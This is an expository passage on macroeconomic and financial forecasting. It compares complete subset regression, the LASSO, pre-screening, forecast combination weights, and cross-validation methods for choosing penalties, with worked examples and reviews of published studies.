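Random subsets were the most accurate of seven methods for 40% of the series. The LASSO and random projection each came first for about 18%. Random subsets beat ridge regression on 67% of the series, the LASSO on 71% and factors on 89%. Their average lead over ridge regression was small, at less than one percentage point of R², so a forecaster who already runs a well-tuned ridge regression would gain little by switching. One who relies on a few factors might gain quite a lot.

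The best subsets were much larger than in the stock return study. If Boot and Nibbering had fixed $k$ throughout, 15 would have given the best average result, and any value from 10 to 30 would have come close. But 15 is only 11% of the 131 candidates, not far from the 17% in the stock return study (2 out of 12). Given the factor $k/K$, one would expect similar shares if both sets of predictors are mostly weak.

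CSR does not need more observations than candidates, because each regression needs only enough data for its own $k$ predictors. When Boot and Nibbering added five lags of every series, they had 781 candidates and as few as 174 observations. The method still worked, but its forecasts got worse, with the R² falling from 18.0% to 12.2% for industrial production and from 9.4% to 2.2% for the Treasury bill rate. Ridge regression and the LASSO also did worse with the longer list.

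Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2015), in *Complete subset regressions with large-dimensional sets of predictors*, developed the theory for long lists of predictors and applied the method to US unemployment, GDP growth and inflation. In their simulations, CSR balanced bias and variance well when there were many weak predictors. It forecast all three targets more accurately than a dynamic factor model or regressions that ignore the wider set of predictors. Judging by the FRED-MD results, a factor model is easier to beat than ridge regression or the LASSO.

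### Dilution of strong predictors

The main weakness of CSR is that equal weights dilute strong predictors. Consider again 50 uncorrelated predictors with $T=200$ and $\sigma=1$, where five have true coefficients of 0.5 and the other 45 have coefficients of zero. A forecaster who knew that five predictors matter, but not which five, might choose $k=5$. Each useful predictor would then appear in a tenth of the regressions, and its average coefficient would shrink from 0.5 to 0.05. The excess forecast error would be 1.02, not much better than the 1.25 from always forecasting the mean.

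The best subset size in this example is 42, which is nearly the full regression. The excess error at that size is 0.21, compared with 0.08 for the LASSO. Ridge regression has the same excess error of 0.21, for the same reason.

Boot and Nibbering's simulations show the same thing. In one design, the target depended only on the ten highest-variance factors out of 100 uncorrelated ones. When the coefficients were largest, the squared error, excluding unpredictable noise, was 58% of the historical mean's for random subsets, 15% for the LASSO and 8% for a regression on the leading factors.

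The problem is less severe when the useful predictors are weaker and the predictors overlap. In another of their designs, ten of 100 correlated predictors had true coefficients of $2\sigma/\sqrt T$, about the size at which a significance test starts to detect them. Averaging over random subsets produced 64% of the historical mean's squared error and the LASSO produced 67%, even though the other 90 predictors had coefficients of zero. CSR therefore fails when the true relationship is sparse and the few useful predictors are also strong, but not because of sparsity alone.

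A forecaster who knows in advance that a predictor is strong can include it in every regression, as Boot and Nibbering did with the target's own lags, and average only over subsets of the others. Otherwise, the forecaster has to identify the strong predictors from the data, for instance by screening the candidates to reduce $K$ before averaging.

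## The case for combining the LASSO with subset regression

The LASSO forecasts best when a few predictors are strong, while complete subset regression (CSR) does best when many are weak. Forecasters rarely know which case they face, and some data sets contain both kinds of predictor, such as an excellent survey forecast alongside dozens of weak indicators. Econometricians have therefore combined selection with averaging in three ways. They cut the list of candidates before running the subset regressions, add a penalty to each regression, or average the forecasts of separate methods.

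### Screening before averaging

The first approach is a form of pre-screening:

1. Regress the target on each candidate separately and record the t-statistic.
2. Rank the candidates by the absolute value of the t-statistic and keep the top $q$.
3. Run CSR on those $q$ predictors.

Garcia, Medeiros and Vasconcelos (2017), in *Real-time inflation forecasting with high-dimensional models*, screened their predictors down to $q=25$ before running CSR with $k=4$, which takes 12,650 regressions. Without screening, their 93 variables would have required 2.9 million, before counting lags. Drawing subsets at random would also have solved the computing problem, so the better reason to screen is that CSR shrinks coefficients more when there are more candidates. With uncorrelated predictors and $k=4$, it shrinks each coefficient to 4% of its least-squares value with 93 candidates and 16% with 25.

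A forecaster can also screen with the LASSO and keep the predictors with nonzero coefficients. If ten series measure almost the same thing and all correlate with the target, a t-statistic ranking may keep all ten, while the LASSO tends to keep one or two. A t-statistic ranking, like the first round of OCMT, also misses predictors that help only in combination.

How much screening helps depends on how strong the predictors are. The next table covers the two earlier cases with 50 uncorrelated predictors, $T=200$ and $\sigma=1$. It gives the approximate excess forecast error of CSR at its best subset size, after a t-statistic screen on the same data.

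| Predictors kept | Five strong, 45 worthless | Fifty weak |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The LASSO's figures were 0.08 and 0.11. Halving the list barely helps in the first case, because the 20 worthless predictors that remain are those with estimated coefficients furthest from zero, and they account for about 90% of the error that all 45 would add. Strict screening works very well if the forecaster happens to keep the right number of predictors, but it loses CSR's advantage when the predictors are weak.

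Jushan Bai and Serena Ng had already applied the same idea to factors in 2008. Their targeted predictors keep irrelevant series out of the principal components:

1. Regress the target on its own lags and one candidate at a time.
2. Keep the candidates whose t-statistics pass a chosen significance level.
3. Compute principal components from those candidates only.
4. Regress the target on its own lags and the first few components, with the number set by a criterion that penalises extra coefficients.

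Jokubaitis, Celov and Leipus (2019), in *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components*, use the LASSO twice in a method of this kind. They first use it to select the monthly indicators, then convert these to principal components and use it again to estimate the coefficients on the components. They forecast investment, consumption, imports and exports for the United States and four euro-area countries from 2005 to 2019. The LASSO methods could beat factor models and simple time-series benchmarks, and adding the principal components improved them further.

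### A penalty inside each subset

The second approach leaves the list of candidates intact and changes how each small regression is estimated:

1. Draw a random subset of the predictors.
2. Estimate its coefficients by ridge regression or the LASSO instead of least squares.
3. Repeat many times and average the forecasts.

For uncorrelated predictors, adding a ridge penalty has the same effect as reducing $k$, because it shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. A LASSO penalty has a different effect, because it removes small coefficients before the averaging shrinks the rest. In the three-predictor example with $k=2$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the coefficients of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.40, 0.07 and 0.

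Ridge regression can help when predictors are highly correlated, since least squares gives erratic coefficients to two near-copies in the same regression. Small random subsets avoid much of this problem without a penalty because, as Cui, Hu and Zheng (2025) point out in *Random Subset Averaging*, they seldom contain highly correlated predictors together. With 15 predictors drawn from 131, any given pair appears together in only about 1.2% of the regressions. With 65 drawn, the share is about a quarter, so the ridge penalty matters more for large subsets.

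The forecaster can also apply a penalty when drawing the subsets, so that promising predictors enter more often. If the predictors are uncorrelated, and a strong one appears in 80% of the regressions and a weak one in 10%, averaging multiplies their coefficients by 0.8 and 0.1 instead of a common $k/K$. This directly addresses dilution without permanently excluding any predictor.

In *Regularized Random Subspace Regressions*, Xiao and Cross (2026) test penalties in the choice of subsets, in the estimation of coefficients, and in both. They use FRED-MD to forecast US inflation, output, unemployment and the federal funds rate. Their methods consistently beat the unpenalised random subsets that Boot and Nibbering studied, as well as several other benchmarks. The gains were most systematic with both penalties, which fits the argument above, since the two penalties address different problems.

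Kotchoni, Leroux and Stevanovic (2019), in *Macroeconomic forecast accuracy in a data‐rich environment*, found similar benefits when they compared six classes of models. Their regularised data-rich model averaging was hard to beat overall and gave the best forecasts of real variables, such as output and employment. *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment* (Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2017), an earlier version of the study that did not include this method, found that ordinary CSR was one of the two best methods for industrial production and employment. Ordinary CSR was therefore a strong benchmark for the regularised version. Both papers also found that the best forecasting equation changed a lot over time, so any ranking of methods is provisional.

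### Averaging the finished forecasts

The third approach is the easiest to carry out:

1. Run the LASSO, CSR and any other methods separately, each with its own settings.
2. Average their forecasts, with equal or estimated weights.

Suppose two forecasts have errors with the same variance $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average has variance

$$\frac{v+v+2\rho v}{4}=v\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

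With $\rho=0.6$ this is $0.8v$, so the mean squared error is 20% lower than that of either forecast. Averaging $n$ such forecasts gives a variance of $v\left(\rho+(1-\rho)/n\right)$, which is $0.64v$ for ten forecasts and stays above $0.6v$ however many are added. Averaging can also help when the forecasts are not equally accurate. At a correlation of 0.6, adding a second forecast with equal weight lowers the mean squared error as long as its root mean squared error is no more than 23% larger than the first one's.

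But the correlation between forecast errors is often higher than 0.6, because every method misses the same unpredictable events. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and each of two methods adds an independent error with variance 0.25. Their total errors then have a correlation of 0.8, and averaging the forecasts lowers the mean squared error by 10%. Monthly stock returns are almost all noise, so the correlation is close to one and the percentage gain is tiny.

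The LASSO selects individual series, while factor models summarise what the series have in common, so it is natural to combine them. *Forecasting macroeconomic time series* (Li and Chen, 2014) compared the two approaches on twenty macroeconomic variables. All its LASSO-based methods beat dynamic factor models for most of the variables, and combining the two reduced the mean squared error further. The combined forecasts were significantly better than the factor forecasts and a random walk. This supports adding the LASSO to a factor model more strongly than it supports adding factors to the LASSO, which was already the better of the two.

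### Forecasting Brazilian inflation

Garcia and colleagues tested the LASSO, screened CSR and simple averages against unusually good expert forecasts. They forecast Brazil's monthly consumer price inflation using data from 2003 to 2015, which gave them only 156 observations. Of their 93 variables, 59 were macroeconomic series and 34 came from the central bank's survey of more than a hundred professional forecasters. They used only variables available on the forecast date, estimated the models on nine-year rolling windows, and forecast from 48 dates between 2012 and 2015. The twelve horizons ranged from five days to eleven months and five days before the inflation figure's release.

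The table gives root mean squared errors in tenths of a percentage point. The last column is for inflation accumulated over the year ahead.

| Method | 5 days | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months | 11 months | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.68 | 4.62 | 2.75 | 33.94 |
| Own past values | 2.30 | 2.89 | 3.26 | 3.18 | 2.64 | 20.75 |
| Targeted factors | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.44 | 14.31 |
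| LASSO | 0.95 | 1.85 | 2.85 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 17.09 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 0.98 | 1.58 | 2.20 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 13.50 |
| Screened CSR | 1.05 | 1.64 | 2.04 | 2.29 | 2.26 | 11.93 |
| Median expert | 0.95 | 1.83 | 2.39 | 2.57 | 2.60 | 16.82 |
| Average of all models | 0.74 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 9.72 |

Among the individual methods, the LASSO did best at five days, where it tied with the median expert, and the adaptive LASSO did best at one month. CSR had or tied for the lowest error at the other ten horizons. Its cumulative error was 30% below the LASSO's but only 12% below the adaptive LASSO's.

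One would expect this pattern if the strength of the predictors changes with the horizon. Just before publication, the experts know nearly everything, and the LASSO methods select very few variables, mostly expert forecasts. CSR puts each of its 25 variables in only 16% of the regressions, so it dilutes the best ones. Further ahead, the experts lose their advantage, many variables become weakly useful, and averaging works better.

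CSR also did well because it avoided large errors. It was the most accurate of the ten methods in only 7% of cases across all dates and horizons. The random walk was the most accurate in 24% of cases, but it was the least accurate in 19% and had by far the largest cumulative error.

When Garcia and colleagues lengthened the windows to ten years, which left 24 forecast dates, CSR still had the lowest cumulative error, at 18.04 against 21.83 for targeted factors and 25.27 for the LASSO. But targeted factors did better than CSR at the four longest horizons. The study supports screened CSR as a good method for medium horizons, but with so few dates and only one country, its results are not enough to rank CSR precisely against its closest rivals.

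### Combining the Brazilian forecasts

Garcia and colleagues then averaged the forecasts in two ways. The simple average of all ten methods, experts included, had a cumulative error of 9.72. The other average covered only the model confidence set, which is built by removing the worst method repeatedly until statistical tests show that the remaining differences could be due to chance. This average was better at most horizons, with an error of 0.42 at five days and 0.71 at one month.

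This second average has a look-ahead problem because the confidence set depended on the errors at all 48 dates. A forecaster in 2012 could not have known which methods the set would include. Garcia and colleagues therefore also chose the set from the first 36 dates and scored the average on the last 12, all in 2015. Its cumulative error was 12.08, against 15.67 for the simple average of all methods. This test removes the look-ahead problem, but it covers a single turbulent year and doesn't compare the combination with CSR alone.

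A more serious reason to doubt the results for both averages is that forecasts of the same month miss the same surprises, so their errors should be strongly correlated. Yet at eleven months the simple average had an error of 1.42 when the best of the ten methods had 2.26, which would require an average correlation of only about 0.2. Garcia and colleagues also report that the experts' errors correlate negatively with those of every model, and they present this as an opportunity to combine forecasts. But at five days the adaptive LASSO forecast is mostly a mixture of expert forecasts and is about as accurate as they are, so its errors can hardly be negatively correlated with theirs.

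The most likely explanation is a sign error. If the calculation reversed the sign of the experts' errors (forecast minus outcome instead of outcome minus forecast), averaging would cancel the surprises that all the forecasts share. A rough check is to treat the errors as perfectly correlated apart from the sign. The error of an average is then the sum of the models' errors minus the sum of the experts' errors, divided by the number of forecasts. For the methods in the confidence set, this gives 0.73 at one month and 0.75 at two months, compared with published figures of 0.71 and 0.80. The result is within about 8% of the published figure at eleven of the twelve horizons.

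A sign error would also explain why the confidence set seemed to improve on the simple average. The set usually dropped some models and kept both expert forecasts, which increased the cancellation. The 2015 check would have the same flaw. The 9.72 is therefore poor evidence for averaging finished forecasts. The results for individual methods, including CSR's 11.93 against the LASSO's 17.09, would not be affected, because squaring an error removes its sign.

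### Dropping most forecasters and averaging the rest

Selection and averaging can also be joined when the inputs are forecasts from people. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, start from the observation that the LASSO shrinks in the wrong direction for this purpose. If 23 forecasters are all competent, a sensible starting point gives each a weight of 1/23, but the LASSO pulls every weight towards zero. Their partially-egalitarian LASSO has two steps:

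1. Regress past outcomes on the individual forecasts with the LASSO, and drop the forecasters whose weights are zero.
2. Shrink the weights of the remaining forecasters towards equality.

They applied it to the European Central Bank's survey, using 23 forecasters' predictions of euro-area growth about a year ahead. The test covered 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016, with weights estimated on the latest 20 quarters. The simple average of all 23 forecasts had a root mean squared error of 1.50 percentage points, compared with 1.52 for the ordinary LASSO and 1.40 for the partially-egalitarian LASSO. The forecaster who turned out to be the most accurate also had an error of 1.40.

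The best version kept about three forecasters and gave them equal weights. It resembles screened CSR, but averages forecasters instead of small regressions. However, Diebold and Shin chose the best penalty using the test results, and even then the improvement on the simple average was not statistically significant ($p=0.15$).

They therefore designed versions that a forecaster could have used at the time. One averages the top forecasters, up to six, using the number that would have worked best over the previous 20 quarters. Its error was 1.44. Another compares all 145,498 possible averages of up to six forecasters, and its error was also 1.44. Letting the number of past quarters used vary as well reduced the error to 1.38, with a p-value of 0.11.

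The much larger search neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because averages of overlapping groups are so alike. As with correlated predictors, selecting forecasters can improve the forecast without showing which of them is best. The original procedure selected the most accurate forecaster in only 27 of the 65 quarters, and the second-worst in 25.

### Equal or estimated weights

Equal weights are rarely the best weights in principle. If $\Omega_e$ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones, the weights that minimise the error variance of unbiased forecasts are

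$$w=\frac{\Omega_e^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1'\Omega_e^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

John Bates and Clive Granger derived this formula in 1969. Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.44 and a correlation of 0.6. The best weights are 0.72 and 0.28, which give a combined variance of 0.92, compared with 0.97 for equal weights.

Estimation error can easily cancel that 5% advantage. Because the weights must sum to one, estimating them amounts to a regression with one coefficient fewer than there are forecasts. As in the first section, each coefficient adds roughly $1/T$ of the error variance, where $T$ is now the number of past observations. With two forecasts, estimating the weights breaks even at about 20 observations. With ten forecasts and 48 observations, estimation adds about 24% to the error variance. With Diebold and Shin's 23 forecasters and 20 quarters, least squares has no unique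 solution.

This explains much of the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) quotes Stock and Watson's 2004 description of it as the "repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods". The paper's remedy is to use past errors to correct the combined forecast. Correcting one average requires fewer estimates than correcting every forecast in it.

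The argument against equal weights is strongest when the forecasts differ greatly in quality. *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy* makes this point about CSR.

That 2025 paper notes that a plain average works poorly if only a few of the regressions perform well, and that it remains biased if many of them are biased. Cui and colleagues object that equal weights ignore differences in predictive performance. Their method estimates weights in two rounds:

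1. Include each predictor in a regression with probability $p$, and build several groups of such random regressions.
2. Within each group, choose non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise the squared errors plus a charge for the number of predictors used.
3. Combine the groups' forecasts with weights chosen in the same way.

The two rounds replace one very large weighting problem with several small ones. Cui and colleagues prove that, in long samples, the second round does as well as the best possible weights on the groups. In their simulations, the method usually beat standard selection and averaging methods, with the largest gains when predictors were strongly correlated. The theory assumes errors of constant variance, which economic data often lack. In the stock return study by Elliott and colleagues, weighting regressions by fit barely helped.

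Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) show in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that tighter constraints on the weights generally reduce the variance of the combined forecast but increase its bias. Unrestricted weights can become arbitrarily large, so their worst-case error has no upper limit. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one limits that error. Equal weights are the extreme case and require no estimation.

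Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, show that equal weights are best exactly when every row of $\Omega_e$ has the same sum, meaning that each forecast's error has the same covariance with the error of the simple average. A forecast should get more weight if its covariance is lower than the others'. This suggests another reason to screen before running CSR. If a few predictors are strong and the rest are worthless, regressions that contain the strong ones should get more weight. Removing the worthless predictors makes the regressions more alike, so equal weighting loses less accuracy.

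Feng and colleagues also blend the two kinds of weights. They estimate the best weights on one period, then use a later period to decide how far to move them towards equality. They tested the blend by forecasting the US equity premium from 13 predictors. One month ahead, its out-of-sample R² was positive for every way they split the sample, with a maximum of 5.41%. This was true even where equal and estimated weights both had a negative R². At short horizons, the blend was almost the same as equal weights. At one and two years, versions of the estimated weights did best. The gains shrank when they extended the data from 2019 to 2024.

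### Screening and estimating on the same data

The main objection to screening is that it uses the data twice. Some worthless predictors pass the screen because their estimates look strong by chance, and the second stage relies on those same estimates.

With uncorrelated predictors, the averaging in CSR with $k=4$ and $q=25$ multiplies each least-squares coefficient by 0.16, so worthless predictors add only about 2.6% of the squared error they would add under least squares on the same short list. Screening is therefore much safer before CSR than before an ordinary regression, though the same shrinkage also weakens any strong predictors on the list.

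Screening predictors on the full sample can also make a forecast test misleading. Suppose a researcher has 200 observations of 50 uncorrelated predictors with no predictive power, and picks the best five using all 200. The researcher then estimates their coefficients by least squares on the first 150 observations and tests the forecasts on the last 50. The out-of-sample R² will be about 5% on average. If the screen uses only the first 150 observations, the R² is about −14%, which correctly measures how the forecasts perform on new data. A pseudo-out-of-sample test must therefore repeat the screening at every forecast date, using only the data available by then.

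Repeating the screen makes the test fair but doesn't remove the lucky estimates from the forecasts. A stricter threshold, such as OCMT's, would let fewer worthless predictors through. Another remedy is to screen on one part of the sample and estimate on the other, so that luck in the first part doesn't affect the estimates. Similarly, Zou and colleagues note that combination weights can be uncorrelated with the forecasts if the two come from different samples, which removes one source of bias.

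Splitting the sample makes estimates much less precise when data are short. Garcia and colleagues had at most 108 observations per window, and estimating on half of them would have roughly doubled the sampling variance of every coefficient. Cui and colleagues avoid the problem by not screening, because they consider candidate models built from screened predictors inherently unstable. Their random subsets do not depend on past outcomes, but strong predictors can then gain influence only through the estimated weights.

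## How to choose the penalty and the subset size

For every method described so far, the forecaster must choose a number: the penalty λ for the LASSO and ridge regression, the subset size $k$ for complete subset regression (CSR), or the number of factors. Forecasters base the choice on errors on held-out data, a criterion that penalizes each coefficient, or a formula from theory. They can't base it on the fit in the estimation sample, because that fit always improves as λ falls or $k$ rises.

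### Four ways to hold out data

Suppose a forecaster at the end of March 2026 has twelve observations. Each pairs the predictors known at the end of one month of 2025 with the target's growth over the following three months. The January observation covers growth from February to April, and the December observation covers January to March 2026. Cross-validation then works as follows:

1. List some candidate penalties.
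2. Set a few observations aside and estimate the model on others, once for each penalty.
3. Forecast the observations set aside and record the squared errors.
4. Repeat with other observations set aside, and average the errors for each penalty.
5. Pick the penalty with the lowest average and re-estimate the model on all twelve observations.

The four main versions differ only in the second step. The table gives one round of each.

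| Version | Set aside | Estimation uses |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | February, June, November | The other nine months |
| Consecutive folds | April, May, June | January to March, July to December |
| Consecutive folds with a gap | April, May, June | January, September to December |
| Rolling origin | December | January to September |

The random version, usually called K-fold cross-validation, assigns the months at random to K groups, or folds, and sets each fold aside in turn. Here K is the number of folds, not predictors. In the round shown, the model forecasts growth from July to September (the June observation) after being estimated on a sample that includes growth from June to August (the May observation) and from August to October (the July observation). Each of these periods shares two months with the one being forecast, so the estimation sample contains part of the outcome.

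With consecutive folds, leaks occur only at the edges. For instance, the March observation covers April to June, so it shares two months with the April observation. A gap of $h-1$ months on each side, here two, removes the overlap. This leaves only five observations for estimation in this tiny sample, but the loss is small in a sample of 700 months. *Asymptotics of K-Fold Cross Validation* credits the gap to Burman, Chow and Nolan in 1994. It also describes Racine's 2000 version, which picks the best forecasting model with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows.

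Rolling-origin validation is a pseudo-out-of-sample test within the estimation sample. To forecast from December, the model uses only observations up to September, the last one whose outcome was known by the end of December. To forecast from November, it stops at August. The method never uses future data, but it tests only the later observations, and the first models are estimated on very little data.

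### The one-standard-error rule

The one-standard-error rule, which Leo Breiman and colleagues proposed for regression trees in 1984, picks the largest penalty whose average error is within one standard error of the minimum. Suppose the average is lowest at $\lambda=0.1$, where four folds have mean squared errors of 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.4. That average is 1.10, and its standard error is the standard deviation across folds, 0.26, divided by $\sqrt4$, or 0.13, so the limit is 1.23. If $\lambda=0.2$ averages 1.18 and $\lambda=0.3$ averages 1.31, the rule picks 0.2.

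The rule gives a shorter list of predictors but usually less accurate forecasts. In the earlier example of 50 uncorrelated predictors, five of them strong, with $T=200$ and $\sigma=1$, the standard error is about 0.11, so the rule would raise λ from 0.08 to about 0.18. The LASSO would then keep less than one worthless predictor on average, instead of about 11, but its excess forecast error would rise from 0.08 to 0.19.

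The rule is so cautious because it treats the two average errors as if they came from separate data. Both penalties are used to forecast the same outcomes, so most of the noise cancels when we compare their errors. We can therefore often detect a difference that is too small to count under the rule.

### AIC, BIC and a formula from theory

Information criteria use the whole sample for estimation and charge for flexibility directly. If a model has $m$ coefficients and a mean squared residual of $\hat\sigma^2$, the two standard criteria are

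$$\text{AIC}=T\log\hat\sigma^2+2m,\qquad \text{BIC}=T\log\hat\sigma^2+m\log T,$$

and the forecaster picks the model with the lowest value. Adding a predictor lowers the first term by roughly the square of its t-statistic. AIC therefore keeps a predictor whose t-statistic exceeds $\sqrt2$, about 1.4, in absolute value. For BIC the threshold is $\sqrt{\log T}$, or 2.3 with 200 observations.

For the LASSO, $m$ is the number of non-zero coefficients. For ridge regression, $m$ is the sum of the shrinkage factors $d/(d+\lambda)$ over the principal components, so it need not be a whole number. Both criteria assume uncorrelated errors, so their penalty per coefficient is too small when forecast periods overlap.

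Theory can also supply λ directly. Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016), in *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, test a standard formula, which in the scaling used here is

$$\lambda=\frac{1.1\,\sigma}{\sqrt T}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{0.1}{2K}\right).$$

It sets the penalty just high enough to exceed nearly every covariance that arises by chance between a predictor and the noise. With $K=50$, $T=200$ and $\sigma=1$, it gives a penalty of 0.24. In the example with five strong predictors, this is three times the best penalty and raises the excess error from 0.08 to 0.31. The forecaster also has to estimate $\sigma$ first.

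### Why the best λ keeps too many predictors

The formula gives a λ that is too high for forecasting. As λ rises, shrinking the strong predictors soon adds more error than removing worthless ones takes away. In the earlier example, raising λ from 0.08 to 0.14 reduces the squared forecast error from the worthless predictors by 0.022 but increases the error from the five strong ones by 0.066. The best λ is therefore low enough to let in many worthless predictors.

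Cross-validation is hard to analyse because it searches for that low penalty, while standard LASSO theory covers only penalties above the largest chance covariance. In the simulations by Chetverikov and colleagues, the cross-validated λ was below that level in at least 96% of samples in every design.

They found another route to a guarantee. Held-out data directly check the models estimated in each round of cross-validation, so those models must be fairly accurate. Chetverikov and colleagues show that they must also be fairly sparse, and then carry both results over to the model estimated on the full sample. With normal noise, the average squared gap between the LASSO's fitted values and the true predictable part is, with high probability, at most of order

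$$\frac{s\log K}{T}\times\log(KT),$$

where $s$ is again the number of non-zero true coefficients. The first factor is the usual LASSO rate, so in long samples cross-validation costs at most a logarithmic factor. A second theorem limits the number of predictors kept to $s$ times several logarithmic factors. With 50 candidates and 200 observations, those factors multiply to more than 100, so the limit exceeds the number of candidates and says nothing about a problem of that size.

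The simulations are more informative about ordinary samples. The true coefficients were 1, −1, 2 and −2 for four predictors and zero for the rest. The table covers four designs with normal noise and five random folds. The error columns show the gap between the fitted values and the true predictable part.

| Observations, candidates | Error, best fixed λ | Error, cross-validated λ | Error, formula λ | Samples in which cross-validation kept more than 10 predictors |
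|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 40 | 0.177 | 0.190 | 1.070 | 92% |
| 100, 400 | 0.424 | 0.514 | 1.355 | 98% |
| 400, 40 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.290 | 90% |
| 400, 400 | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.421 | Over 99% |

Across all twelve designs, the error of cross-validation came within 6 to 21% of that of the best fixed penalty, while the formula's error was two to six times that of cross-validation. These results strongly support cross-validating the LASSO for forecasting, and they are an equally strong reason not to read the selected predictors as the true ones. But the theorems and simulations assume independent observations and a sparse truth. Economic time series violate the first assumption and may violate the second.

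### The dispute over random folds

Forecasters traditionally hold out the end of a series, which wastes data, while machine learning practitioners often use random folds and pay little attention to dependence over time (Bergmeir and Benítez, 2012, *On the use of cross validation for time series predictor evaluation*).

Whether dependence matters comes down to one term. Let $\varepsilon$ be the noise in a held-out outcome and $g$ the forecast's deviation from the predictable part. The squared error is then

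$$(\varepsilon-g)^2=\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon g+g^2.$$

The first term is the same for every penalty, and the forecaster wants to minimise the last. Cross-validation ranks penalties correctly on average if the middle term averages zero, which it does when observations are independent. If the estimation sample contains information about $\varepsilon$, the forecast moves towards the noise, and the recorded error is too small.

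Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, prove that random folds are valid for purely autoregressive models, whose only predictors are the target's own past values, provided the errors are uncorrelated. Once the lags account for all the dependence, the noise in neighbouring observations doesn't help predict the noise in the held-out one. In their experiments, random folds also compared well with holding out the end of the series and with leaving gaps.

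Lusompa (2025) argues in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* that uncorrelated errors are not enough to prevent bias in cross-validation. In an autoregression, this month's noise becomes part of next month's predictor. The coefficients therefore depend on the held-out noise even when the held-out month is excluded from the estimation, so the middle term is generally not zero. The bias disappears in long samples, and Lusompa suggests that leaving out blocks may work better in short ones.

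Lusompa is right that the result is not exact, but the note doesn't measure the bias. For an autoregression with a few lags, a rough expansion gives a bias of order $1/T^2$, while the estimation errors that cross-validation compares are of order $1/T$. With several hundred months of data, the bias should rarely change the choice, though it could matter with a short sample and many lags.

A more serious problem is that the errors are often correlated. One cause is a model with too few lags. In *CVar {forecast}*, Caceres and Hyndman describe an R function that runs the cross-validation and then tests the residuals for correlation. They warn that if the test finds any, the cross-validated errors can understate the true error and forecasters should not use them.

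Forecasting several periods ahead is the other cause of correlated errors, and adding lags does not remove this correlation. If the target is the sum of $h$ independent monthly shocks, the errors of two observations $m$ months apart share $h-m$ of those shocks, so their correlation is $r_m=(h-m)/h$. For twelve-month growth, the errors in adjacent months have a correlation of 0.92.

How much damage this does depends on the predictors too. Let $\varphi_m$ be a predictor's correlation with its own value $m$ months earlier, and let

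$$A=\sum_{m=1}^{h-1}\varphi_m r_m.$$

Suppose a forecaster adds an irrelevant predictor, uncorrelated with the others, to a least-squares regression and cross-validates by holding out one observation at a time. The true expected squared error rises by about $(1+2A)\sigma^2/T$, because overlapping observations contain less information, while the cross-validated error changes by about $(1-2A)\sigma^2/T$.

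With three-month growth and a predictor whose autocorrelations are 0.9 and 0.81, $A$ is 0.87. Including the worthless predictor then adds $2.74\sigma^2/T$ to the true error but lowers the cross-validated error by $0.74\sigma^2/T$, so including it looks like an improvement. For a predictor with no persistence, $A$ is zero and both errors rise by the same amount. Random folds are therefore most misleading when the horizon is long and the predictors move slowly, as interest rates and valuation ratios do. A gap of $h-1$ periods removes the problem in this example.

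### A test of each modelling choice on US data

Most forecast comparisons rank complete methods, so they can't show whether the best one did well because of its penalty, its tuning or something else. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020; published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2022) compares 46 models to separate these effects. The models differ in whether they are linear, how they condense or shrink the predictors, how their settings are chosen, and which loss is minimised during estimation.

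The study used FRED-MD data from 1960 to 2017 to forecast industrial production, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates. The horizons were 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months, and the test covered the 456 months from 1980 to 2017. Some models used only the target's own lags, while the others also used the full data set. The estimation sample expanded each month, and each model's settings were reconsidered every two years.

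The analysis then treats each modelling choice like a medical treatment:

1. Divide every squared forecast error by the variance of the target and subtract the result from one, which gives each forecast a score comparable to an R².
2. Regress the scores on indicators for the models' features, with a separate intercept for every combination of target, horizon and date.
3. Read each feature's coefficient as its average effect on the out-of-sample R².

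The separate intercepts restrict comparisons between models to identical tasks, so a month that every model forecasts badly, such as the start of a recession, favours none of them.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared four ways to tune autoregressions and factor models with lags: BIC, AIC, cross-validation with five random folds, and rolling-origin validation on the last 25% of the estimation sample. The table gives each method's effect on R² relative to BIC, in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate test on quarterly data, with targets such as GDP and consumption.

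| Tuning method | Monthly, own lags only | Monthly, factor models | Quarterly, factor models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.2 | −0.3 | −8.3 |
| Rolling origin | −1.3 | −1.4 | −6.7 |
| AIC | −0.4 | −0.6 | −4.7 |

In monthly data, only rolling-origin validation was significantly worse than BIC. It did especially badly in recessions, probably because its short validation window often contains no recession, whereas random folds average over the whole history. In a wider comparison that included ridge regression, the LASSO and nonlinear methods, random folds did at least as well as rolling-origin validation for almost every target and horizon.

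Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that random folds are the best practice if a forecaster has to cross-validate. But in their quarterly results, random folds did worst in the factor models. Quarterly samples have a third as many observations as monthly ones, so a method that tends to choose large models harms forecasts more. BIC is the safer choice for a factor model in a short sample.

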